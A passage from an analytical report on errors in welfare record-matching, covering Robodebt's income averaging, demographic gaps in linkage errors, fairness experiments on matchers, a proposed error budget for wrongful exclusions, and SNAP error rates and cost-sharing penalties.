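Averaging was the more damaging error. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax data usually gave only a yearly total. If the department had no fortnightly figures, its system spread the income evenly over the period the employer said the person had worked.

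Suppose a man works for one employer all year. He earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. For the other 13 he gets no shifts, correctly reports no earnings and receives the full benefit of A$550. His total earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to A$100. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights he claimed, and bills him A$5,850. He doesn't owe this money, even though his tax record is accurate and the department has linked it to the right person.

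Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. If someone on benefits all year fails to declare A$2,600 earned in one fortnight, the average is A$100 a fortnight, too little to reduce the benefit, although the true overpayment is A$550. The ombudsman asked whether the department had modelled how many debts averaging would overstate or understate, and it had not.

Students and casual workers were especially exposed. According to an expert report for the royal commission, described on Austaxpolicy, the tax and academic years don't coincide, so a student's earnings can vary widely within a tax year. The job dates employers reported could make this worse, because an employer might report one continuous job, from the first day to the last, for a student who worked for two weeks in each holiday.

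Five of Glenn's complainants had their debts recalculated using better information:

| Complainant | First debt | Revised debt | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms H | A$5,875 | A$0 | The tax data showed a full year in a job that she had left in November. |
| Mr S | A$3,777 | A$0 | He was a casual security guard who said he claimed only when he wasn't working. |
| Ms G | A$2,914 | A$610 | Letters went to an online account that she had set up for health insurance. |
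| Ms D | A$2,203 | A$332 | She had casual jobs with three employers and couldn't work out how to enter her fortnightly pay. |
| Ms B | A$1,442 | A$268 | Letters went to her parents' address while she was overseas. |

The combined total fell by 93%. These people had complained, so their debts were probably less accurate than most.

About 20% of the people the department contacted turned out to have no debt, much as under the old manual process. Glenn was reassured by this and objected to calling it an error rate. He was right that asking someone to explain a discrepancy isn't an error, but the other 80% can't all be counted as correct debts, because many people never replied and the system calculated their debts by averaging. In the department's 2015 pilot, only 40% of people made contact after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax data.

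### Which error did more harm?

Averaging almost certainly caused most of the harm. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the programme "relied heavily" on it. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a government summary, the commission found that the scheme did not comply with the income rules in social security law. In 2020 the government had already reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

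InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reports that more than A$750 million was wrongly recovered from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. There is no comparable figure for employer-name errors, and some cases may involve both causes, because the system could fail to recognise an employer and then average the wages that appeared undeclared. But better name matching would not have helped Mr S or the man in the example above, because employer names did not cause the errors in their cases.

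The ombudsman's report appeared in April 2017, more than two years before the programme ended. Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department, and mostly recommended clearer letters, more help and further evaluation. This approach was weak because a clear warning about averaging doesn't make an averaged debt correct or lawful.

### How claimants came to bear the burden of proof

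Under the manual process, a compliance officer who couldn't get payslips from a claimant used the department's legal powers to request payroll records from the employer. The officer could average annual income only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures. From July 2015, the department stopped asking employers, and claimants had to disprove the averaged figure. Glenn lists this change among the programme's main efficiencies. It helped the department plan for about 39 times as many reviews as before, partly by giving claimants the hardest part of the work.

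Claimants had 21 days to respond, although some reviews went back to 2010–11. The tax office tells people with simple tax affairs to keep records for two years, and the department's website had advised keeping employment records for only six months. Some employers had closed or changed hands. The department could have compelled banks and employers to produce the records, a power claimants lacked.

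Even people who responded could end up with a false debt. Until January 2017, the department's letters asked them to "confirm" their income and gave no number for its compliance helpline. Mr S accepted the annual figure online because it was correct, without realising that the system would count part of it as income in fortnights when he had no work. If nobody replied, the department applied the tax data, added a 10% recovery fee and could pass the debt to a collection agency.

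Ms H sent bank statements and an employment contract, but staff told her she could do nothing without payslips and a certificate from her former employer. These documents were unnecessary because the department already had on file that she had left the job in November 2010, which it had confirmed with the employer that December.

The department made some improvements in early 2017 but kept averaging people's income. It gave people 28 days from receipt of the letter to reply, sent the first letters by registered post, accepted bank statements through the online system and stopped automatically adding the recovery fee when people didn't reply. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that the agency generally not recover a debt while someone is disputing it, and that governments open the rules behind automated decisions to independent experts.

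### The 2026 settlement

A Federal Court judge approved a further Robodebt settlement, worth A$548.5 million, in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 registered claimants would share A$475 million of this, an average of A$3,800 each. An earlier agreement for A$112 million did not take account of the evidence uncovered by the royal commission.

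In September, Parliament passed the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill, which exempts settlement payments from certain rules, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The government had promised that the payments would be tax-free and would not reduce recipients' benefits. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that payments were due before the end of 2026. In August, Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported that Omni Bridgeway, which funded the case, was challenging a decision to halve its A$71 million commission.

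## Who is most likely to be wrongly linked or missed?

Record-linkage errors, like those from Robodebt's averaging, affect some groups more than others. False matches mainly affect people whose details are the same as many other people's, while missed matches mainly affect people whose details differ between databases.

Kamat and Gutman trace missed and false matches to two properties of the fields being compared. A field is reliable if it usually agrees when both records belong to one person, and unreliable fields cause missed matches. A field is discriminating if it rarely agrees by chance, and weakly discriminating fields cause false matches. The Fellegi–Sunter model represents these properties with two probabilities, *m* and *u*, and software often estimates a single value of each for the whole population. If a group's surnames are unusually common, records of different people in that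 group will score too high. If its members often move or change their names, two records of the same person will score too low. Applying one match threshold to everyone then produces different error rates for different groups.

### How much weight a name deserves

In the earlier search among a million car owners, one person in 500 had the claimant's name. The table shows what changes with a more common or rarer name when an owner matches her on name, birth year, locality and father's name.

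| People with her name | Likelihood ratio for the name | Score for all four fields | Chance that the link is right | Links to strangers per million such claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 45 | 25.2 | 44% | 15,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 450 | 28.5 | 89% | 1,500 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 45,000 | 35.2 | 99.9% | 15 |

Agreement on the rarest name is 1,000 times as strong as agreement on the most common name, a difference of about ten points. Software that uses one average weight for every name would give all three women 28.5 points. If the agency linked records at that score, it would be 1,000 times as likely to link a stranger's car to the woman with the most common name as to the woman with the rarest.

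Frequency-adjusted weights correct this by using a separate *m* and *u* for each name. In an example from *Probabilistic record linkage*, 70% of the true pairs have the surname Smith and 30% have Sayers. Agreement on Smith multiplies the odds of a match by only 1.6, while agreement on Sayers multiplies them by 5. An agency can get part of the benefit by adjusting only a few names. *Evaluation of record linkage of two large administrative databases* reports that researchers linking Brazilian records of stillbirths and dengue calculated separate weights for the five most common names, including Maria and Santos.

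The adjustment protects people with common names from false matches, but it can hurt them when the agency is looking for proof of eligibility. Suppose a state searches a payroll file of a million workers, which has no fathers' names, and there is a 60% chance that the claimant is in it. If a record agrees with her on name, birth year and locality, the chance that it is hers is about 96% if she has the rarest name but under 3% if she has the most common one. That is below even the 5% threshold that the cost rule gave for such searches, so the state would not link a woman with the most common name to her own payroll record. The weights are right, but the three fields don't contain enough information to identify her.

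Lists of name frequencies also have gaps. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) describes the 2020 US census file, which lists 156,620 surnames and covers about 90% of the population. Among voters in North Carolina and Florida, 10% of those with a listed surname were Hispanic, compared with 28% of those with a listed first name but an unlisted surname. Software that gave every unlisted surname an average weight would undervalue a match on a rare surname, which is good evidence that two records belong to the same person. National frequencies can also overstate the value of a match, when a name is rare nationally but common in the claimant's neighbourhood.

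### Shared addresses and changing details

Twins are easy to confuse because they share identifying details. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* reports that when researchers linked babies' hospital records to their mothers' records in England, twins and other multiple births made up about 20% of the false matches but only 2.7% of the true ones. In the children's intensive care records that Hagger-Johnson and colleagues studied, 110 of the 176 false matches paired records that agreed on sex, birth date and postcode, but at least one record in each pair lacked an NHS number. Same-sex twins who live together would produce this pattern.

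Records of unrelated people who live in hostels or other shared housing can be confused in a similar way. The English hospital rules therefore exclude communal postcodes from matches based only on sex, birth date and postcode. This prevents some false matches, but it leaves one fewer way to recognise a hostel resident without an NHS number as the same patient.

Surname changes at marriage are a common cause of missed matches. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* found that software matched men correctly more often than women, mainly because women's surnames changed more. Of the people it failed to link correctly, 64.7% had completely different surnames in the two databases. *An approach to linking education, social care and electronic health records* cites earlier evidence that ethnic minorities' records more often contain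 misspelt names and wrong birth dates, and that people in these groups move more often. Estimated birth dates, such as the default of 1 January, can cause both wrong links and missed matches.

A typing error affects a short surname more than a long one. On Jaro's measure of similarity, one wrong letter lowers the score for "Smith" from 1 to 0.87 and for "Li" from 1 to 0.67. *Describing the linkages of the immigration, refugees and citizenship Canada permanent resident data* found some of the lowest linkage rates among people born in East Asia and suggested that short and common surnames were responsible. People with such names can therefore be missed or wrongly linked more often.

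### What studies of real records have found

Hagger-Johnson and colleagues also compared error rates between groups of patients in their 166,406 admissions. The table shows each group's odds of having at least one error, relative to White patients, after allowing for age, sex, deprivation and differences between hospitals.

| Ethnic group | Odds of a false match | Odds of a missed match |
|---|---|---|
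| Black | 4.1 times | 3.6 times |
| Asian | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Other | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| Mixed | 1.6 times (not significant) | 1.2 times (not significant) |

The estimates for false matches are imprecise because few patients had one. For Black patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 9.4. But the pattern matters when choosing a threshold, because if a group has more false matches and more missed matches, moving the threshold to reduce one error makes the other worse.

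Boys had 1.8 times the odds of a false match compared with girls. Children from the most deprived areas had slightly lower odds of a missed match than those from the least deprived, but children with no deprivation score, usually because their postcode was missing, had three times the odds.

The English census suggests larger gaps in missed matches, but it is weaker evidence. Statisticians linked 94.6% of people in the 2011 census to health service registers. *Ethnic differences in COVID-19 mortality in the second and third waves* reports that the odds of not being linked were 5.8 times as high for the "other" ethnic group as for White British people, 4.4 times as high for the mixed group and 4.1 times as high for the Chinese group. If 4% of White British people were not linked, for example, odds 5.8 times as high would mean that about 19% of the "other" group were not. Some of these people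 may never have registered with a doctor, and Randall, Brown and colleagues (2018) warn in *Sociodemographic differences in linkage error* that comparing linked and unlinked records confuses missing records with linkage errors.

*Validating linkage of multiple population-based administrative databases in Brazil* used a dataset with a known number of true matches. It found that 98% of the links were correct, but that the software missed mothers more often if they had less schooling or were of mixed ethnicity, who are some of the people a benefit programme might most want to reach.

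The most recent large comparison is Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*. Reviewers checked 62,000 pairs of Indiana records by hand. Depending on the database, a Fellegi–Sunter matcher found 70–97% of true pairs across age groups and 85–99% across racial groups. (The text also gives a minimum of 58% by race, which is incompatible with the reported F1 scores.) Much of the variation was between databases rather than groups. For example, the matcher did worse for Asian, Black and White people alike in newborn screening records than in the state's main health records.

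The researchers ran the matcher separately within each group, so the results don't show what would happen if all groups shared one threshold. Gaps between groups can also be hard to measure. Two of the four databases had no data on race or ethnicity, including the Death Master File that US states must soon use to check Medicaid enrollees. To compare false matches by race, a state would need to rely on its own enrolment records.

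### Experiments on fairness

Writing a name in a different script can change a matcher's decision. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) gave small language models pairs of names, one a usual name and the other an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname, and asked whether both belonged to the same person. When asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the true pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. It correctly rejected nearly all the pairs that belonged to different people in both scripts.

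Most of the missed matches between Devanagari names were due to the score threshold for accepting a pair. Adding a constant to the model's score for these names, chosen using a separate set of people, raised the share of true pairs found from 6% to 81%, while wrong acceptances rose from 1% to 5%. But another model, Gemma-2-2b, had the opposite bias and accepted about three-quarters of the Devanagari pairs that belonged to different people, so an agency would need to measure the correction for its own matcher. The tests used aliases, which are harder to match than the spelling variants in welfare records, and models much weaker than the best ones now available.

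*Through the Fairness Lens* (Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 record matchers, partly on two datasets built from real people's names. One dataset imitated checking airline passengers against a no-fly list. Black people made up 20% of the passengers but 52% of the list. MCAN, a neural network, made false links in 19% of its matches for Black passengers and 5% for White passengers. Simpler machine-learned matchers made no errors on this data, so the gap was avoidable. A welfare agency could create a similar gap by searching a police or debt database in which one group is over-represented.

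The other dataset contained academics in China and Germany. Ditto, another neural matcher, found 59% of the true pairs for the Chinese group and 85% for the German group. Of the links it made, 77% were correct for the Chinese group and 94% for the German group. This second gap is less convincing because the researchers had removed 80% of the non-matching pairs that involved German academics, which left fewer opportunities for false matches in that group.

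A small change in threshold can also affect whether a matcher looks fair. On music data, the matcher Ditto met the researchers' fairness standard for every genre at a threshold of 0.60 but failed it for seven genres at 0.65. The test had only about 27 true pairs, though, so one or two songs could change the result for a genre.

Moslemi and Milani (2024), in *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration*, therefore measured gaps between groups across all thresholds and tried to reduce them by adjusting the scores. Their method ranks each group's scores and replaces scores at the same rank with their weighted average. In one example, the scores halfway down the two rankings were 0.39 for the minority and 0.31 for the majority, so both became about 0.34.

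On one set of product records, making link rates equal across groups widened the combined gap in error rates from 19.5% to 30.9%, because the method ignored which pairs were likely to be true matches. Adjusting likely matches and likely non-matches separately cut the gap to 7.4%. Equal link rates could be just as misguided a goal in welfare, since one group may really own more cars than another and so have more true matches.

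Adjusting match scores can't help people whose records the system never compares. Blocking methods determine which records are compared, and Moslemi, Balamurugan and Milani (2024) tested eight of them in *Evaluating Blocking Biases in Entity Matching*. On the same product data, the share of true pairs kept differed between groups by 18 percentage points with one method and by one point with another. Even a perfect matcher would have had the 18-point gap, because it can't link pairs that blocking has removed. In a welfare system, blocking on surname could similarly remove true matches for women who change their names when they marry.

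These experiments are better evidence of how gaps arise than of how large they would be in a welfare office. The "minority" in the product data was Microsoft software, and some of the other gaps favoured the minority. Shahbazi and colleagues note that privacy rules keep most suitable records about people out of public datasets. The hospital studies used real records, but children in intensive care are not typical benefit claimants. Common surnames, name changes and missing numbers also occur in benefit databases, so similar gaps are likely, though their size may differ.

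### One threshold, group thresholds or more data

Using one threshold for everyone can still be discriminatory. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, for instance, a rule that puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An agency's best response is to apply the threshold to a well-calibrated probability that accounts for name frequency and missing fields. A 95% probability then means the same for everyone, although people with common names will still have more missed matches.

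An agency that uses a single threshold does not need ethnicity data to make decisions, but it needs some to check whether error rates differ between groups. Collecting this data raises privacy concerns, which the agency can reduce by auditing a sample and keeping the data away from caseworkers. Without error rates for each group, an agency can overlook a failure concentrated in one of them, like HMRC's in Northern Ireland.

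Separate thresholds for each group could bring error rates closer together. *FairEM360* (2024) describes software that goes further and lets users choose a different matcher for a disadvantaged group. Supporters can fairly argue that a single threshold already treats groups unequally in practice. But British law generally doesn't allow a public body to justify treating someone worse because of race, and US courts apply their strictest test to racial classifications by government. The agency would also have to record or guess each claimant's ethnicity, and guesses based on surnames are much less precise for names that aren't on the census list.

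Group thresholds are also crude, because a woman with a rare surname would get the wrong threshold if most people in her ethnic group had common ones. Adjusting for the frequency of her own name, or the script of the record, targets the cause more directly and doesn't require knowing her ethnicity. This adjustment could still disadvantage a group indirectly, so the agency would need to test its effects.

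Of these options, only using more identifying data can reduce both errors at once. For the woman whose name one person in 50 shares, a match on all four fields gave a 44% chance that the car was hers. If the last four digits of an identity number also matched, the chance would rise above 99.9%. If they clearly differed, the agency could usually rule out the link.

The objection to collecting more data is that data protection law in Britain and the EU limits agencies to the personal data they need, and that a larger database does more damage if it leaks or officials misuse it. The Dutch court objected to SyRI partly because of how much data it could combine. An agency can address much of this objection by requesting an extra field only when a match is uncertain and deleting it afterwards.

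However, identity numbers can create a new inequality. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* found that NHS numbers were missing more often for ethnic minorities, foreign patients and people with no fixed address. In Jharkhand, households without a linked Aadhaar number were poorer than average. Claimants without a number therefore need another way to prove who they are.

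## How much wrongful exclusion should a matching system be allowed to cause?

Better identifying data reduces linkage errors but doesn't eliminate them, so an agency that acts on matches will wrongly stop some people's benefits. It can set a limit on wrongful exclusions in advance, or find out afterwards how many it has caused, as HMRC did. A limit is only useful if the agency can measure its wrongful exclusions against it.

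### Measuring false matches

The most direct way to estimate the share of false links is to have people check a random sample of the links a system has made. If 10 out of 500 are false, the estimate is about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%. The agency can get a more precise estimate for the same effort by drawing more of the sample from links near the match threshold, where mistakes are more common, and reweighting the results.

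The checkers need evidence that the matching software didn't have. Someone who rereads the ration record of Syed Ali and the car registration of Syed Hyder Ali might well repeat the software's mistake, while a visit to the family would probably settle the question. Haque and Mengersen warn that clerical review is expensive and slow, and that reviewers sometimes still can't tell whether a link is correct.

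Another method is to run the matcher on records whose true matches are already known. Some files, like the children's intensive care records, contain a reliable identifier that testers can hide from the software. Testers can also invent two files and decide which records match. The results apply to welfare only if the test records resemble welfare records in their spelling variants, missing fields and similarities between family members.

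Statisticians can also estimate the share of matches that are false without a sample of pairs whose true status is known. Belin and Rubin's 1995 method treats the match scores as a mixture of two distributions, one for matched pairs and one for unmatched pairs. Haque and Mengersen report that it performs well when the distributions are far apart, so it is least dependable when the two kinds of pairs are hard to tell apart.

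In 2025, Robach and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the share of false links that works with any matcher. The agency adds invented people to the larger of its two files, equal to 10% of its existing records, and runs the linkage as usual. Any link to an invented person must be false. Suppose the larger file has 100,000 records, the agency adds 10,000, and the system makes 30 links to the invented people. There are ten times as many real records, so about 300 of the links to real records are probably false. If the system made 6,000 links to real records, about 5% of them are false.

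Robach and colleagues tested this on Italian and American surveys in which they knew the true matches. Their estimates were off by about 15% of the true value on average, so a true share of 10% would typically come out between 8.5% and 11.5%. Estimates from the matchers' own probabilities were off by 20% to 200%. The new method sometimes failed badly too, and in one test its estimate was more than double the true share of about 7%.

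An auditor could use this method without seeing the software's code, which would help with a secret system like Samagra Vedika. But the surveys had no names, only fields such as sex, birth year and region. In welfare records, many false matches are between twins or other relatives, and randomly generated strangers may resemble claimants less closely than relatives do. The method would then underestimate the false share.

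### Why missed matches are harder to find

Testing with invented people doesn't reveal missed matches. To test for those, the agency would have to invent a second record for a real person, with realistic errors and changes of address, but it often doesn't know what kinds of errors its records contain.

Checking a random sample of rejected pairs doesn't work either. In the earlier car search, suppose a million people claim food aid and 2% of them own cars. A rule that requires all four fields to agree misses about 8,400 of these 20,000 owners. That is about one missed match in every 120 million of the trillion rejected pairs, so a sample of a few thousand would almost certainly contain none. The agency can instead check pairs just below the threshold. It will find some missed matches there, but not those with very low scores or those that blocking kept the system from comparing.

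Sampling people is better. Suppose a state searches for payroll records of 10,000 claimants, finds 8,000 and finds nothing for the other 2,000. It picks 500 of those 2,000 at random, asks them for payslips and searches the payroll file by hand. If 40 of them are in the file, the system probably missed about 160 people, or 2% of those it should have found. The payslips also show how many people have jobs that are missing from the file, a problem that better matching couldn't fix. Some claimants won't reply, though, and they may be the ones whose records are hardest to match.

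### Hand and Christen's objection to the F-measure

The F1 score, also called the F-measure, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of true pairs found). In 2018 the statistician David Hand and the computer scientist Peter Christen objected to comparing matching systems by this score.

They showed that the F-measure is also a weighted average of precision and recall. If *L* is the number of links a matcher makes and *M* is the number of true matches, then

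F = [*L* / (*L* + *M*)] × precision + [*M* / (*L* + *M*)] × recall.

The F-measure gives more weight to precision when a matcher makes more links, because the number of links (*L*) varies between matchers while the number of true matches (*M*) is fixed. Comparing two matchers by their F-measures therefore holds them to different standards. The weights should depend on how harmful each error is.

The table shows two invented matchers searching for the same 1,000 true pairs.

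| | Matcher A | Matcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Links made | 700 | 1,500 |
| False matches | 20 | 500 |
| Missed matches | 320 | 0 |
| Weight on precision | 41% | 60% |
| F-measure | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In a search for disqualifying facts, matcher B would put 25 times as many people at risk of wrongful exclusion as matcher A. In a search for proof of eligibility, matcher A would miss it for 320 people and matcher B for none. F-measure does not distinguish the two matchers, so an agency choosing between them needs to count false matches and missed matches separately and weight them by the harm they cause, as the cost rule does.

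### A proposed error budget

An error budget sets limits on these harms before a system starts. The budget below is a proposal with illustrative numbers, but its parts have precedents. Fellegi and Sunter's method starts from two error levels that the agency chooses. Robach and colleagues aimed for a false share below 10% and considered a linkage unreliable if no threshold could achieve that. Britain's National Audit Office told HMRC to state how much risk it would accept.

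| Limit | Illustrative ceiling |
|---|---|
| Wrongful exclusions a year per 10,000 eligible claimants | 5 |
| Share of adverse actions that are wrong | 5% |
| Days without payment a year per 10,000 eligible claimants | 50 |
| Wrongful exclusions a year per 10,000 eligible claimants in the worst-affected group | 10 |

The first two limits are both necessary because an agency can meet one and badly fail the other. HMRC's 2025 rollout wrongly suspended only a small share of recipients, but most of its suspensions were wrong. Conversely, an agency that rightly stopped 200,000 benefits could wrongly stop another 10,000 and still keep wrongful stops under 5% of all its stops.

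Under the limit on days, a mistake that lasts years counts for more than one that lasts a week. With 980,000 eligible claimants, a limit of 50 days per 10,000 claimants allows 4,900 days in total. A single case as long as Bismillah Bee's wait of more than seven years in Telangana would use up over half of that. To apply the limit, the agency would need to record when each wrongful exclusion began and ended.

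The limit for the worst-affected group is needed because a low average error rate can hide a high rate in one group. In the car search, for example, claimants with very common names were ten times as likely as those with typical names to be linked to a stranger's car. An agency should examine groups defined by name frequency, region or missing identity numbers as well as by ethnicity. Small groups will have few errors to count, so the agency may need to sample them more heavily.

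None of the systems described earlier seems to have operated under such a budget. The closest example may be a set of goals in New Mexico's food-aid programme, described below.

### From the ceiling to the matcher

The earlier car search shows what these limits require of a matcher. Of the one million claimants, 980,000 are eligible and 20,000 own cars. The vehicle register lists one million owners.

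The first limit allows 5 wrongful exclusions per 10,000 eligible claimants, or 490 people. The second depends on how many car owners the agency finds. The four-field rule finds about 11,600, so the agency could wrongly exclude at most about 610 people and keep its wrong actions to 5%. The limit of 490 is stricter, so it applies. (If only 0.1% of claimants owned a car, the second limit would allow only about 30 wrongful exclusions, because there would be far fewer correct ones.)

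Some of the 490 will lose their benefit for reasons other than a false match, such as a car they sold last year that is still in their name. If the agency sets aside half of the 490 for those errors, 245 remain for false matches:

245 / 980,000 = 0.025%

The matcher may therefore link at most one in 4,000 eligible claimants to a stranger's car. Since it compares each claimant with a million owners, no more than one comparison in 4 billion may produce a false match. If each claim covered a household of four, and one member's car disqualified everyone, the limit per person would be about one in 16,000.

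The four-field rule links 0.15% of eligible claimants, or 1,470 people, to strangers, which is six times the limit. The agency could have staff investigate every link before acting on it, but they would have to catch five out of every six false links to meet the limit.

Or the agency could compare full birth dates instead of birth years. If one in 365 strangers born in the same year shares the claimant's birthday, expected false matches fall from 1,470 to about four. If the birthdays agree in 95% of true pairs, the agency will still find about 11,000 car owners instead of 11,600. Default dates such as 1 January would make the improvement smaller, but false matches could rise well above four and still stay under the limit of 245.

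### When to stop the system

A budget also needs a rule for what happens when a system exceeds it. HMRC kept opening cases after it realised that something was wrong. If it had already committed to a stopping rule, staff wouldn't have had to decide under pressure whether to stop.

The rule has to allow for chance. Suppose that before acting on each batch of flags, the agency fully investigates 400 of them at random. If exactly 5% of the flags are wrong, it should find about 20 errors, but sometimes more. It could agree to pause if it finds 28 or more, which would happen in only about one in 20 such batches. If 8% of the flags were wrong, it would pause about 80% of the time.

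During a pause, benefits would continue while the agency checks a larger sample and looks for the cause. A false alarm would therefore have fairly minor consequences, so the agency could reasonably choose a trigger lower than 28. A random sample of 20 suspensions, rather than 400, would be enough to detect a failure as large as HMRC's, because about 12 of the 20 would have been wrong.

### What SNAP measures

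Governments already measure some of these errors, but usually for a whole programme rather than for its matching system. For example, SNAP, the US food-aid programme, measures wrong payments and wrong denials separately and treats them very differently.

The SNAP payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits paid. States review about 50,000 households' files a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rechecks about half of them, according to FOX 5 NY's *FY25 state payment error rates for SNAP benefits*. USDA (2026) put the national rate at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion. Overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points of this and underpayments 1.33 (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026, *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*).

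The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the 2025 law that also introduced the new Medicaid checks, states with high payment error rates must pay a share of that cost starting in October 2027.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | States in this range in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | 16 |
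| 10% or more | 15% | 19 |

Six of those 19 states, including Georgia at 15.21%, had rates of at least 13.33%, so the law delays their payments by at least a year. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% and may now owe about $100 million in the first year.

*Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026) reports that a bipartisan bill unveiled in Congress on 6 December would delay the states' contributions until fiscal year 2030, though it had not passed at the time. States have asked for more time partly because many of their computer systems are decades old, and some want to try AI tools for catching errors (Marketplace, *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors*, 2026).

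Wrongful denials don't count towards the payment error rate. If a family entitled to $300 a month receives $200, the rate includes the $100 underpayment, but it includes nothing if the state wrongly refuses the family altogether.

USDA counts these mistakes in a separate case and procedural error rate, which is the share of denials, terminations and suspensions with an error. The rate was 43.81% in fiscal year 2024, ranging from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024*, 2025). It includes late or unclear notices and procedural mistakes as well as wrong decisions. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, therefore misreads a rate above 50% as meaning that a state wrongly denied or cut off more than half of the eligible people.

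USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives a more useful breakdown for fiscal year 2023. The overall error rate was 44.5%, but the decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases. The 17% rate is the closest official figure to the second limit in the proposed budget, and it is more than three times the illustrative ceiling of 5%. It covers errors of every kind, so we can't tell how many came from record linkage. It may also be too low because, as FRAC points out, a state's refusal counts as a proper denial even if the applicant couldn't get through to a caseworker for the required interview.

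The consequences for the two rates are also unequal. FRAC reports that a state must write a corrective plan if its denial error rate is above the national average, but that in 2018 Congress abolished the bonuses for low rates. The national average is a weak standard because it rises when states get worse, whereas the limit for payment errors stays at 6%. The average rose from 23% in 2016 to 45% in 2023, so a state could have nearly doubled its denial error rate and still avoided a plan.

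New Mexico HCA's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* lists the state's own goals of a 6% payment error rate and a 1% "negative error rate", which covers denials and closures. A numerical goal isn't enough by itself, since the state's actual payment error rate that year was 16.81% and its federal denial error rate the year before was 53.56%.

### What the penalties reward

Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, works out how the payment error formula affects a state's incentives. Adding a household lowers the state's error rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. States therefore have a reason to enrol eligible people whose circumstances are easy to verify and avoid enrolling others.

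Suppose a household is entitled either to a full benefit or to nothing. A state with the national error rate of 10.62% can lower its expected rate by refusing the household whenever the chance that it is ineligible exceeds 10.62%. At that threshold, the household is still 89% likely to qualify. By the cost rule, refusing it makes sense only if wrongly refusing a family does about an eighth as much harm as wrongly paying one. States have other reasons not to refuse people, including the law, but the penalty by itself encourages this trade-off, which most harms people whose records are difficult to match.

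It isn't clear how states have responded. The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026. Bergh and Rosenbaum, of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), believe some states have made access harder in order to reduce errors. CBPP's *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) adds that participation fell by more than official forecasts predicted, which suggests people the law didn't target are losing aid. Corinth compared states with stronger and weaker incentives to cut their error rates, and found no link between those incentives and how far caseloads fell.

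Corinth's result is evidence against the simplest version of CBPP's explanation but, as Corinth acknowledges, the comparison would miss any effect that was similar in every state. The law expanded work requirements at the same time. Caseloads alone can't settle the question, because they don't show how many of the people who left were still eligible.

The sharp cut-offs also let sampling error change how much a state pays. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, find that states' costs will vary considerably from year to year by chance alone. Nebraska's rate was 5.90%, so a slightly different sample of files could have put it over the limit, at a cost of about $20 million. An error budget with penalties would have the same weakness unless it allowed for sampling error.

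### Is any number of wrongful denials acceptable?

Some people will object that any wrongful denial of food is unacceptable, and that an agency that publishes a limit on such denials gives itself permission to let some families go hungry.

Any method of checking eligibility will wrongly exclude someone. Officials who visit homes make mistakes too, and Jharkhand's ration shops failed many households even without fingerprint machines. A government could coherently choose to give food to everyone who asks, which would avoid nearly all wrongful denials, but one that restricts aid to people on low incomes has already accepted some risk of error. If it sets no limit on wrongful exclusions, their number will usually be unknown rather than zero, as in Telangana.

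US law already tolerates a specific amount of error in payments. The payment error rate excludes monthly errors of up to $58 for eligible households. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025) raised that threshold from $57. A ceiling on wrongful denials would set a similarly explicit limit on a more serious error.

The objection is right that a limit can turn into an allowance. An agency that wrongly excludes 3 people per 10,000 under a limit of 5 may see no reason to improve. So the limit should only determine whether a system may keep running. It shouldn't affect anyone's right to have a mistake corrected, or excuse an error that the agency could easily have prevented. HMRC's decision to move its payroll check would have been bad even if total wrongful exclusions had stayed within a limit.

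The objection is most convincing when people go without food, because back payments can't replace missed meals. For food aid, an agency could set this limit at zero for unconfirmed matches and keep paying until it has confirmed the link. It would then pay some ineligible people for a few extra weeks, at a modest cost.

### Would strict limits let fraud through?

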